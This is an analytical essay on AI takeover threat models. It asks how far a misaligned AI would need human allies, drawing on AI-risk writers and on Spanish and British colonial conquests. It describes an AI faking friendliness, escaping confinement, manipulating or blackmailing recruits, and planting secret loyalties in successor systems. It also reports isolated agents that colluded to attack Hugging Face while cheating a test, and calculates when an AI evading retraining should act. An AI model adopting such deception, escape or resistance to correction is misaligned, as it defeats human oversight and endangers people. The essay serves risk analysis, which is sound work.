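The uses overlap, so an AI that failed to persuade people to release it might escape by hacking, and one with enough money could hire people it could not persuade. Bostrom also thinks one ability can produce others. An AI good only at AI research could use that skill to give itself empathy and political judgement. He therefore warns against imagining a superintelligence as a clever but socially awkward person, since that description might fit an early system but not what it later became.

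According to the reading-group guide, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. This is far more demanding than superhuman persuasion, which means being clearly better than the best individual persuaders. An AI with a social manipulation superpower would have to outdo every government, political party, church and advertising agency together, including any AI tools they used. Because the definition is relative, the AI could also lose the superpower without getting any worse, if everyone else improved.

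The takeover itself has four phases. In the table, the last column shows what part people play.

| Phase | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-criticality | Becomes increasingly useful for improving itself | Researchers build it and do most of the work |
| Recursive self-improvement | Becomes the main force behind its own improvement and may gain superpowers it lacked | Researchers contribute less and less |
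| Covert preparation | Makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes if necessary | Supervisors believe the pretence, and some may help it escape |
| Overt implementation | Carries out the plan openly | Nothing the AI needs, and it may kill them at the start to remove opposition |

Persuasion matters most during covert preparation, when much of it is concealment. Supervisors who believe that the AI is harmless help it by doing their normal work, which is much easier to get people to do than breaking a law or betraying an employer. By the last phase, the AI needs nobody's cooperation. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, states the premise as an ability to bring any resources on earth under control, "including humans".

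This account of when an AI stops needing people depends on one system improving quickly in the second phase. If an AI improved slowly, or if several systems improved together, perhaps no single system would surpass the rest of civilisation at anything. An AI in that position could not safely act in the open and would need people for longer.

Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom gives persuasion a much larger, decisive role. He imagines a power with such an enormous technological lead that it could get other nations to lay down their weapons by running an extremely effective propaganda campaign for global unity.

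Bostrom also identifies an advantage that an AI would have over human plotters, who might betray one another. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power, thirty-five of them might then exclude the other twenty-five, so each of the sixty has reason to fear being excluded. An AI that acts as a single agent does not have this problem, but one that relied on human allies would face some of it, since the allies could still turn on one another or on the AI.

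### Danger without general superintelligence

Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, argues that an AI might be able to take over without being superhuman at everything, as long as it had the particular abilities that a takeover requires. Sotala calls these crucial capabilities and concentrates on three that could do great damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How skilled an AI would have to be at each to be dangerous depends on the defences. Sotala makes this point about biological weapons, and it seems equally true of manipulation. For example, an AI that imitates a chief executive's voice can do much less in a company that confirms every large payment in person.

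"Disjunctive" means that any one of several routes would be enough. Each added route therefore raises the total probability, whereas each added step in an argument like Carlsmith's lowers it. If three independent routes each had a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Real routes are unlikely to be independent. If people proved very hard to manipulate, for instance, every route that relied on manipulation would become less likely.

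Sotala also points out that an AI might not have to persuade anyone to release it. Its developers might release it to make money or keep up with competitors, or because they trusted it, thought confinement was wrong, or were close to death and desperate. Criminals or terrorists might release one for their own purposes. An AI could also be in charge while still confined. Sotala imagines a corporate adviser that has never been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by going against it. The managers have in effect become human proxies, and the AI has won them over mostly through good results.

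An AI with modest abilities might also act early. If two systems could each take over given enough time, each has a reason to move before the other, even if its odds are poor. Sotala therefore adds a lower threshold, "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a catastrophe that kills at least ten million people. An AI skilled at manipulation might reach this level by provoking a war, though the war would not by itself give the AI control of anything.

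Barnes, in *Risks from AI persuasion*, considers what persuasive AI might do before any system can plan strategically over long periods. The essay draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. Barnes expects persuasion to be easier to train than long-term planning because feedback comes quickly. With $100 million, a developer could pay people $20 an hour for 5 million hours of conversation, or 30 million ten-minute chats, each followed by a question about what the person now believes. But people's answers just after a chat may not match what they believe or do a month later.

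Barnes describes three levels of success, each of which an AI reaches if it works on about half of the people who try it:

- A highly competent persuader tells people in advance that it may lie and show them fake videos. They still trust it more than any other source for the next few days.
- A companion forms an emotional bond over several months and influences someone's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would.
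- An assistant is so reliable on everyday matters that people also turn to it on questions they cannot check, and let it filter their news.

Barnes gave a 15% chance that the first would become technically possible at least a year before AI could do long-range strategic planning, and 30% for each of the others. Barnes called these "very made-up numbers", and they date from the period of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The highly competent persuader would only have to bring people back for more advice before its influence wore off, not convert them permanently.

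In this account, people would use persuasive systems to spread their own ideologies and would shield their children from everyone else's, until society split into closed groups or settled into stable authoritarian rule. This could happen without any AI seeking power. Barnes rates it, as a separate threat, at perhaps a tenth of the size of more standard alignment failures. But the two overlap. Barnes suggests that about a quarter of scenarios resembling alignment failure would involve significant persuasion across society, and that almost all would involve some deception. Once an AI can plan better than people, Barnes regards manipulation as just one of its tools.

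### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, bases the takeover argument on the number of AIs rather than their superior ability. He assumes an AI that can do whatever a human can do when working remotely from a computer, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first one, around 2036, could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

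Some round numbers illustrate how the figure gets so large. Suppose that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that one running copy performs 10¹⁴ per second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky says his own estimate is equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware, and their number might reach billions.

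Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it, then considers whether they would win. The coordination assumption matters a great deal because people would also rely on AI systems for their defence. If many of those systems stayed loyal, the attackers would lose much of their advantage in numbers.

People could still switch off the servers that the copies run on, so the AI systems could recruit human allies to help them. Karnofsky lists manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats as ways to do this, along with honest promises to treat helpers well if the AI systems end up in charge, as they expect to. The AI systems would give their allies valuable inventions or instructions for making money. In return, the allies would rent servers and buy property for an "AI headquarters". Because the property would officially belong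 to humans, the authorities might find it hard to detect the danger or respond to it.

From there, the AI systems could recruit more people, develop weapons and have robots built with hidden controls, in some cases by workers who did not know about the controls. They might use threats to win over political leaders or the heads of AI companies, and a government might agree to protect the site. Eventually other countries would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small states today. Karnofsky also describes how the AI systems could start without allies, by pretending to do ordinary work on a company's servers while using the servers for their own plans.

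The human allies in Karnofsky's scenario have a longer and more varied job than the person who mixes the vials in Yudkowsky's. They sign leases, hold bank accounts and deal with officials, and they must keep doing so as the site grows. Most of this is ordinary business that people can do without being won over to the AI's cause.

A large number of AI systems could also approach many more people than a human recruiter could, but each approach would risk exposure. If they openly asked a million people for help, and one in 10,000 agreed while one in 1,000 told the police, they would gain 100 allies and prompt 1,000 reports. They would do better to choose people carefully or make their requests look like normal commercial offers.

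### What a conversation can do

All these arguments assume that an intelligent enough AI could get people to do things, and they cover the AI in much more detail than the people. Academic work has a similar gap. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered infrastructure, politics or the role of society. Their review left out blogs, where much of this debate has taken place.

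In a review of Bostrom's book quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether greater intelligence brings greater power at all. He observed that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared without giving any animal control of the world, a point similar to Carlsmith's about chimpanzees and mice.

A more specific objection is that an AI in conversation receives only what the person tells it and can respond only with words, sounds or images. A chess program far stronger than any human would still lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces. The economist Bryan Caplan has said he is confident that no intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. Even with a perfect understanding of psychology, an AI would have to learn enough about a particular person from a few replies to persuade them, and that person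 could end the conversation at any time.

People who persuade others also usually have something besides words. An employer can offer a salary, and a friend can withdraw their company. Famous historical persuaders often depended on circumstances too. Rasputin, the Siberian mystic, influenced the last Russian tsar and his wife largely because they hoped he could heal their haemophiliac son. He did not win over others at court, and some of his opponents murdered him.

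The objection is convincing against sudden mind control but weaker against an AI that has months to persuade someone, knows their work and family, and can spend money. An AI also gains more ways to influence people as they give it their email, their accounts and their business decisions. The objection would have little effect on Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, in which the AI could pay a stranger to mix some vials.

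### People as careful listeners

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, author of *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), told the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people are harder to influence than they ought to be. His main argument is evolutionary. Communication lasts only if it benefits both sides, because listeners who usually lost out would stop listening. Mercier thinks people are generally good at judging whom to trust, and he rejects the idea that they began gullible and had to learn suspicion. He also thinks mass persuasion by politicians, preachers and advertisers hardly ever changes public opinion much.

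Mercier also distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide what people do, from reflective beliefs, which mostly do not. Someone may repeat a conspiracy theory for years without acting on it. An AI that needed people to act would have to change their intuitive beliefs, which is harder than getting them to agree in a chat.

Barnes found some evidence for this view. Only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017. Propaganda studies tended to find small effects, such as one or two percentage points of the vote, although most tested only small amounts of exposure. MKUltra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments, had little success. More recently, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reached the conclusion in its title after a study with 770 participants.

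Mercier's case is strongest against an AI that converts whole populations through messages. It is less reassuring about individuals, because even if only susceptible people can be persuaded, an AI that can talk to millions could look for them. They would also need to control something useful to the AI.

People may also be worse at judging when to trust a machine than when to trust a person, though this is so far only a hypothesis. They judge speakers partly by signs such as hesitation, obvious self-interest and reputation. A fluent, knowledgeable AI with no visible stake in the matter might seem trustworthy by these signs without lying.

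### Deals that need no trickery

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find something that really is in their interest and show them true evidence of it. This does not depend on gullibility, since a careful listener will check the offer, find that it is good and accept. Binder therefore treats honest persuasion as a lower limit on how persuasive an AI could be, and expects even this limit to be well above human level for a sufficiently intelligent system.

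Any two people can make only so many useful deals with each other. Binder thinks the most powerful persuaders get around this by arranging trades among many people and taking a share of the gains. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democrats' leader in the US Senate when the post carried almost no formal authority. Johnson learned what each senator wanted and treated all 203 committee seats as something he could trade. He also exchanged votes, campaign money and help with local projects. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but he had given them what they wanted, and they knew that future favours depended on him. An AI could track far more people and search through far more possible trades than Johnson could.

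This kind of persuasion can be dangerous even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose that 1,000 people each receive an offer worth 10 to them, and that each acceptance gives the AI a little more power, which leaves all 1,000 people worse off by 0.02 each. Whatever the others do, a person who refuses gives up 10 to avoid losing 0.02, so everyone accepts. Each person then gains 10 but loses 1,000 × 0.02, or 20, for a net loss of 10. Vigilance does not protect them, because each has correctly judged that accepting is in their own interest.

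Giving rewards immediately would also reduce the problem that no court can hold an AI to its promises. Johnson's senators got their committee seats while he was still in a position to ask for something in return. But a good deal is much harder to find when the request is obviously criminal. An officer who might go to prison for life would want an enormous reward for joining a coup, and would benefit from it only if they survived. Johnson was also an elected senator, bargaining within an institution that everyone involved wanted to keep.

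Competition could limit what an AI gains this way. If several systems offered deals, each would have to accept a smaller share, and people might use their own AIs to compare offers and negotiate. Binder doubts that the systems would stay evenly matched. One that found slightly better trades could spend the proceeds on information and influence, use those to find even better trades, and end up with most of the market.

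## Whether a misaligned AI would need human allies at all

In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, people are useful to the AI for about a week. In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems keep recruiting people until governments hesitate to attack the site the systems have built. How long a real system would need people depends on the work involved. The table lists five kinds of work that a takeover would require.

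| Stage | What people supply now | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | Electricity, chips, repairs, and the choice to leave the system on | Robots throughout the supply chain |
| Gaining money and computing power | Contracts, bank accounts, legal identity | Theft, online earnings, access inside an AI company |
| Acting in the physical world | Hands, senses and practical know-how in millions of places | General-purpose robots |
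| Overcoming armed resistance | Soldiers, pilots, mechanics, weapons workers | Autonomous weapons and factories |
| Governing afterwards | Officials, police, and workers who keep production going | AI administrators and robot workers |

An AI can also depend on people without having to recruit them. As long as ordinary life continues, power-station engineers will keep generating electricity because they are paid to, so an AI that relies on that electricity hardly needs to persuade them. Persuasion matters for someone like an army officer, who will not join a coup without being given a reason to.

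### Staying in operation

An AI that is already running needs little from people from hour to hour, as long as the power stays on and nobody shuts it down. Over several years it needs far more, because chips fail, power stations wear out, and making new parts takes mines, chemical plants and complex factories. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about when machines could do all this alone, between Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra calls AI "self-sufficient" if it could maintain itself and keep growing its own population after a plague had killed every human. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them.

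Many of those people know things that no textbook contains. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and manuals behind. The rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could relearn the rest by trial and error. Lee is less sure that it would be profitable, because if skilled staff are not what limits a chip factory's output, replacing them saves little more than their salaries.

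A misaligned AI that released a lethal pandemic today would therefore destroy itself along with its victims. One that only frightened people into striking or cutting the cables to its data centres might not last much longer. Cotra accepts that an AI would have to be self-sufficient before it could kill everyone. But a takeover does not require extinction. Emperors and slave owners controlled people they depended on. An AI in charge of a country could leave the miners and engineers in their jobs, and most of them might carry on working.

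Before that point, the AI's main problem would be the few people who could switch it off. It could try to look harmless, or run copies on machines they did not know about. Its accomplices might also include other AI systems. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes an incident in which 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then jointly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to cheat on a test rather than to survive, but they had found hundreds of collaborators without approaching any humans.

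### Gaining money and computing power

An AI needs people least at this stage. With stolen money, it could rent servers through a web page, as any customer does. Larger sums would be harder to use, since banks check identities and data centre owners want a signature from someone they can sue. The human recruits Karnofsky describes could help here by signing leases and holding property.

An AI inside a technology company might not need human recruits to gain control. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, quotes Cotra's account of how a group of misaligned agents could do so as the company handed them more of its work. Eventually they would run the company's operations and develop its future AI systems. The company would keep paying for their chips and electricity, believing that they were working for it.

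Davidson and colleagues explain how such control could outlast any one system. A chief executive could order an AI workforce to build secret loyalties into the next generation of AI, which would build them into the generation after that, until secretly loyal systems reached the armed forces. No other human would have to know. A misaligned workforce could do the same on its own behalf. Each employee the company had replaced with AI would be one fewer potential whistleblower.

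### Acting in the physical world

Sufficiently capable robots would replace the workers who climb telephone poles, crawl under floors to join cables and notice when a pump sounds wrong, but an AI might not have to wait for such robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes an intermediate stage in which AI does the thinking and people do the physical work. The AI tracks what many people are doing and adjusts the plan in real time. Forethought thinks this stage will probably come before fully autonomous robot factories because it requires only better thinking from the AI.

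Cotra and Lee discuss workers who wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's instructions exactly. Such workers would need no expertise, which would widen the AI's choice of allies. An AI that could not recruit a chip engineer might manage with anyone who had steady hands. Cotra asks whether a few thousand such workers could fill the gaps in an economy that otherwise ran on millions of machines. Lee thinks it would take far more, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of the work, someone has to be at that mine. He also hopes that people would refuse to live this way.

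Cotra thinks a great deal depends on whether an AI population needs help from a million people, 100,000 or 1,000. She argues that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could make a takeover feasible. An AI might be able to find a few hundred people, but it could not secretly recruit tens of millions.

Robots are improving quickly. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record. But it ran on a pre-mapped track in its own lane, and a human crew followed in case it broke down. Running is also easier for a robot than handling objects. Lee points out that picking something up without crushing it takes the right amount of force, and that human hands are full of touch sensors. Cotra thinks poor control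 software holds humanoid robots back more than poor hardware does. If so, a better AI could make existing robots useful almost immediately.

Cotra says manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. If they built 10,000 in one year and doubled production every year, the total would pass one million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth. Lee estimates that going from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots would take 10 to 20 years. He warns that the number of robots matters little if each one's elbow motor wears out after a week. He also wrote six years ago about small delivery robots, which worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere but still haven't.

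Others expect a much faster change. According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, the forecaster thinks superintelligent systems would invest heavily in robotics and create a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories as governments did in wartime. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, answers that nobody can copy global supply chains that quickly, because moving the materials for a machine civilisation takes a long time however clever the planner is. Wartime conversions also had willing workers. An AI that tried to repeat them before it had robots would need car companies, their suppliers and their staff to cooperate, although a profitable order for robots might be enough to persuade them.

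### Overcoming armed resistance

Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could end a ruler's dependence on soldiers. In one of their scenarios, military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots follow presidential orders, and in the rush to deploy them, nobody makes clear whether the law takes priority over those orders. A leader with such a force could stage a coup without winning over any officers. Strikes against the new regime would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs. The plotter in this scenario is human, but a misaligned AI that controlled the same robots wouldn't need human supporters either.

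Governments might accept this danger because they fear one another. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that countries will need AI to defend themselves against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. She expects every military eventually to depend on AI completely. Developers are also likely to train all these systems in broadly similar ways. If the American and Chinese systems were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate to remove both governments, even if they had different goals. Steckler treats the 2026 forum post *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over* as a summary of such arguments. Their central claim is that an AI would not have to raise an army because governments would build one and hand over control, which would create the robot soldiers Arendt imagined but without a human owner.

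Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer who now works at the research institute GovAI, thinks this is unlikely. He describes three routes by which an AI could gain hard power:

- It takes over existing weapons, most often drones and other systems that the armed forces have already entrusted to AI.
- It makes its own weapons, in factories that it builds or seizes or with workers whom it persuades.
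- It gets the armed forces not to fight, by threatening, extorting or cajoling leaders into ordering them to stand down, or by controlling something as dangerous as the American nuclear arsenal.

Steckler argues against the idea that a misaligned AI could take over existing weapons, starting with the size of the American military. It has over 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, in about 80 countries and territories. It operates thousands of combat aircraft, hundreds of warships, thousands of tanks and artillery pieces, and millions of small arms. Most of this equipment is physically guarded, operated by humans and not connected to the internet. As one company commander among hundreds, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and guns. He says that AI agents that fully controlled the internet and the power grid could have disabled virtually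 none of it.

An AI could take over such a force only if the military first replaced much of its equipment, and Steckler expects this replacement to be slow. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles made horses obsolete. The American nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots and use narrow AI, and crews still have to switch them on or load them onto catapults.

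The armed forces have been much quicker to adopt AI for planning. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to help select targets in its 2026 campaign against Iran. The model worked through a military software platform and generated and ranked roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In January the Pentagon had ordered its staff to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release, and in May it increased the number of companies allowed to supply models on its most secret networks from one to eight. But it missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

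Progress on weapons that move and fire by themselves was slower. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), which drew on interviews with Pentagon officials, Ukrainian soldiers, companies and academics, found that most military AI was still narrow tools that helped people process data, and that drones needed a lot of attention from their pilots. The Army was trying to speed up progress by simplifying how it buys such systems, as Myers (2026) reported in October in *Army's new command plans to streamline autonomous warfare acquisition*.

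On this evidence, people still did nearly all the fighting in late 2026, but AI had begun to influence what they attacked. This weakens the protection that Steckler sees in slow adoption. Pilots who bomb a target because a trusted system ranked it first are still in the loop, but if the system is misaligned, they are unwittingly helping it. Kane and Chaudhry worry that operators will defer too readily to fluent recommendations with precise coordinates. A misaligned AI could exploit that deference to start or prolong a war, though it would have much more trouble getting the same pilots to bomb their own parliament.

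Adoption might also speed up under threat. In a longer study, Steckler concludes that a total war with a country such as China would lower most of the barriers, but the United States would still lack replacements for Chinese drone parts and the factories to build drones in huge numbers. Paul Scharre, who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argues in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that war could become too fast for people to follow, so that competition forces militaries to take people out of decisions even if none of them wants to. Steckler's historical examples are weak evidence about such a war, because most of them come from a military without an urgent reason to change. The cavalry is a partial exception, since some units were still on horseback as the Second World War began.

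An AI might also do without most of the equipment Steckler lists. A few battalions can be enough for a coup, and Davidson and colleagues add that an AI could design new weapons instead of stealing old ones. RAND, an American research organisation, raises the possibility that a single software update could put millions of civilian robots under a hostile AI's control, though it adds that existing security practices could reduce the risk if companies applied them properly. Steckler's strongest general point is that a takeover needs many unlikely events to happen together. That makes any one route improbable, but his three routes are alternatives, so a serious obstacle on one does not block the others.

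His objection weakens the killer-robots argument, but it also implies that slow automation increases a misaligned AI's need for human allies. If tanks and helicopters stay offline and in human hands, an AI cannot hack them, so it has to influence their crews or commanders.

### Governing afterwards

After defeating its opponents, an AI would still need food, fuel and chips, and at first people would produce most of them. People would also collect taxes, run courts and police the streets. In a plan from a forum discussion, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, the AI secretly rules through human puppets during this period while it builds robots. It might secretly advise the ruler of a dictatorship, but in a democracy it would need an elected figurehead. The robots would operate machinery built for people, so the AI would not have to redesign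 every factory.

The same plan lists several weaknesses. The country would be most vulnerable to outside attack while the robots were being built. Taking over several countries at once would be hard because each has a different system of government, and every delay would give rival AI systems time to capture countries of their own. Even after using a small robot army to win a war, the AI might lose control of the country if the puppets' officials found out that it was giving the instructions.

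Once machines could run the economy, the remaining human helpers would lose their bargaining power. Davidson and colleagues warn that the human leader of an AI-enabled coup could replace everyone, including the closest allies, with loyal AI systems. A misaligned AI could do the same. In selectorate theory's terms, its winning coalition would shrink to nobody. Some people who foresaw this might still help because they expected the AI to win regardless and thought its gratitude would be worth something.

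### The period when allies matter most

Human allies matter most to an AI after it can plan strategically and before machines can do the physical work. It has little use for allies earlier because it would not know what to do with them, and it no longer needs them once machines can do that work. Forethought argues that AI-directed human labour requires only cognitive advances, which is a reason to expect such a period. Its length depends mainly on how quickly robots develop.

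Forecasts of how long that period would last range from months to decades. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. If AI became capable of strategic planning three years from now, the period would last about seven years on Cotra's middle estimate and 47 on Lee's. Kokotajlo thinks it could be over within months, because the AI that could plan a takeover would also design the robots.

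Persuasion might be most dangerous towards the end of the period of automation, when a takeover would need only a few hundred people. Near the start, the AI would depend on tens of millions of people and could not risk disrupting the economy that employs them. As automation reduced that number, a group small enough to recruit in secret could supply more of the human help the AI still needed.

An AI might also prefer to wait for robots. Suppose it has a 5% chance of taking over now with human allies, and would have a 40% chance once robots could do the work instead. Suppose too that each year there is a 20% chance that its developers discover its aims, retrain it or replace it. If the robots are *n* years away, waiting gives it a 0.4 × 0.8ⁿ chance of success. That is 8.4% for a seven-year wait and 4.3% for a ten-year wait, and waiting is better than acting now if the robots are up to a little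 over nine years away.

These numbers are invented, but they show how oversight could affect the AI's choice. If the yearly chance of discovery or replacement rose to 50%, the break-even point would fall to three years. An AI facing that risk would have to seek human help sooner and accept much worse odds. But if it expected its replacement to share its aims, it would lose little by waiting.

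## Small forces that conquered through local alliances

In the early sixteenth century, a few hundred Spaniards brought down the two largest empires in the Americas with forces made up mostly of indigenous allies. In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo treated these conquests as evidence that an AI could take over from a weak starting position. Historians disagree about what the Spaniards themselves contributed, and the answer affects how far an AI could repeat their success.

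### The argument from the conquistadors

Kokotajlo was responding to a view he had heard from other researchers, that taking over the world requires more power than everyone else combined. On that view, a conqueror must either start as something like a great power or grow much faster than the rest of the world for a while. An AI that starts in a laboratory with little money would therefore need godlike intelligence or technology.

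In the talk, Kokotajlo instead described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror can start small and defeat rivals one at a time. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, and beaten rivals may join as well. The conqueror also tries to become a Schelling point, the option people settle on when they want to match one another's choices but cannot confer. Soldiers face the same problem in Singh's account of coups.

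Kokotajlo's examples were Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized ports around the Indian Ocean. He concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer a huge region even if it has a tiny share of the region's resources, only moderately better technology and skill, and little knowledge of the place. The force's own side can even be divided, as when Cortés had to fight an army sent to arrest him and Pizarro's side fell into civil war.

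Kokotajlo thought weapons alone could not explain conquests like Cortés's, because 500 local warriors with the same equipment would probably not have conquered Mexico. He guessed that the Europeans also had strategic and diplomatic skill, acquired in earlier conquests. He suggested a similar scenario for AI, in which groups of people go to war and some of them have AI advisers. The advised side would win, and by the end the advisers would be the real rulers, with obedient humans putting down the disobedient ones.

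### Cortés and the Tlaxcalans

Cortés sailed from Cuba after its governor had withdrawn permission for the voyage, and landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 Spaniards. The Aztecs' island capital, Tenochtitlan, had about 250,000 people. But the Aztecs took tribute and soldiers from the cities they had defeated, and were widely hated, according to World History Encyclopedia. Cortés learned about these divisions through interpreters, chiefly Malintzin, a woman whom a Maya community had given to the Spaniards as a slave.

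Cortés's most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a nearby state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards before joining them. Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, thinks they joined mainly out of terror. Cortés burned more than ten villages, one of which had over 3,000 houses, while his long-range weapons kept the Tlaxcalans from doing the same to his camp. The Tlaxcalans already had a powerful enemy in the Aztecs and could not risk keeping the Spaniards as a second.

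The Tlaxcalans also had their own aims, which *La que pudo haber sido traición* (Juárez, 2020) sums up as vengeance for their dead and freedom from Aztec encirclement. The chronicler Diego Muñoz Camargo reported that Cortés promised them a share of everything they conquered together. But he wrote decades later and had a reason to stress such promises. *Native conquistadors* (Carballo, 2021) explains that he took his history to the Spanish king as part of a Tlaxcalan effort to win concessions by claiming unbroken loyalty. Tlaxcala's rulers also strengthened the alliance by marrying their daughters to Spanish officers.

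The joint army reached Tenochtitlan in November 1519. The historian Barbara Mundy estimates, in a programme carried by LAist, that about 20 indigenous soldiers were marching with each Spaniard by then. The Aztec ruler, Moctezuma, received the Spaniards as guests, but in 1520 they massacred people at a religious festival, and the Aztecs drove them out. Between 400 and 600 Spaniards died in the retreat, along with at least 1,000 Tlaxcalans.

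The alliance could easily have ended after this defeat. The Aztecs offered Tlaxcala peace if it would destroy the survivors, which Xicotencatl the Younger, one of its leading nobles, had long wanted to do. The Tlaxcalans sheltered the Spaniards for five months instead, though the first town to feed them charged them gold for the food. Juárez argues that the Tlaxcalans would have seen breaking an alliance after a defeat as cowardice, and that they had no guarantee the Aztecs would keep the peace.

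Meanwhile, ships brought the Spaniards supplies, and Texcoco, the second most powerful city in the Aztec empire, changed sides. New World Encyclopedia's *Battle of Tenochtitlan* reports that Cortés had roughly 1,000 to 1,400 Spaniards and 80,000 indigenous allies for the final siege, from May to August 1521, against 100,000 to 300,000 defenders. On those figures, Spaniards made up less than 2% of his force. The true share may have been even smaller, because Spanish soldiers who petitioned the king for rewards understated how many indigenous people had fought, according to *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest*.

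Tlaxcala fared better after the war than most of its neighbours. It remained a semi-autonomous "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century, and its people received royal privileges and helped to conquer and settle other regions. But they had to accept the Spanish king and the Catholic religion. The Tlaxcalans had judged the newcomers' strength well, but Carballo thinks the allies expected Spain to rule as a dominant city in their own world did, by taxing the others and mostly leaving their politics and religion alone. Spain was instead building an empire that ruled its subjects directly.

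### Peru, the Indian Ocean and Bengal

Pizarro arrived in Peru with fewer than 200 men. An epidemic had killed the Inca emperor, and two of his sons had fought a war over the succession. In November 1532 the winner, Atahualpa, came to meet Pizarro with largely unarmed attendants, and Pizarro seized him. Atahualpa's subjects continued to obey him while he was captive, so the Spaniards could give orders through an administration they could not have built.

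Other Andeans joined the Spaniards, including supporters of the losing brother and peoples who wanted to be free of the Incas. Dyck's (2024) review of eight recent books, *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, mentions thousands of Cañari warriors who accompanied a single Spanish captain. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had put on the throne, besieged them in Cuzco. Fewer than 1,000 Andeans helped defend the city at first, but the number passed 4,000 after two of Manco's brothers changed sides.

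Albuquerque's opponents had guns too, and no epidemic had weakened them. He took Goa in 1510 after Timoji, a local Hindu sea captain, told him that the city was poorly defended and joined the attack. The next year he captured Malacca, a rich trading city on the Malay Peninsula, with little more than 1,000 men. But he held ports and did not try to govern the large states inland. Because the Portuguese controlled the sea, they could also choose where to attack and reinforce any port in danger.

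The British East India Company's victory at Plassey in 1757 depended even more on a bargain. Bengal's bankers and courtiers were already plotting against its young ruler, Siraj ud-Daulah, when the Company's commander, Robert Clive, made a deal with Mir Jafar, a general who wanted the throne. Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, roughly two-thirds of them Indian, against about 50,000. Mir Jafar and his fellow conspirators commanded most of the opposing army but stood aside while Clive won. Neither side could be sure of Mir Jafar's loyalty until the outcome was clear.

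The Company gained about £2.5 million from the victory, and Clive personally received £234,000. Mir Jafar got his throne but owed so much money and depended so heavily on Company troops that he could not act independently. The Company replaced him in 1760, and in 1765 it acquired the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Clive had won by buying the inaction of a few men who commanded thousands of soldiers, so he did not need to persuade the people of Bengal.

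### What the newcomers contributed

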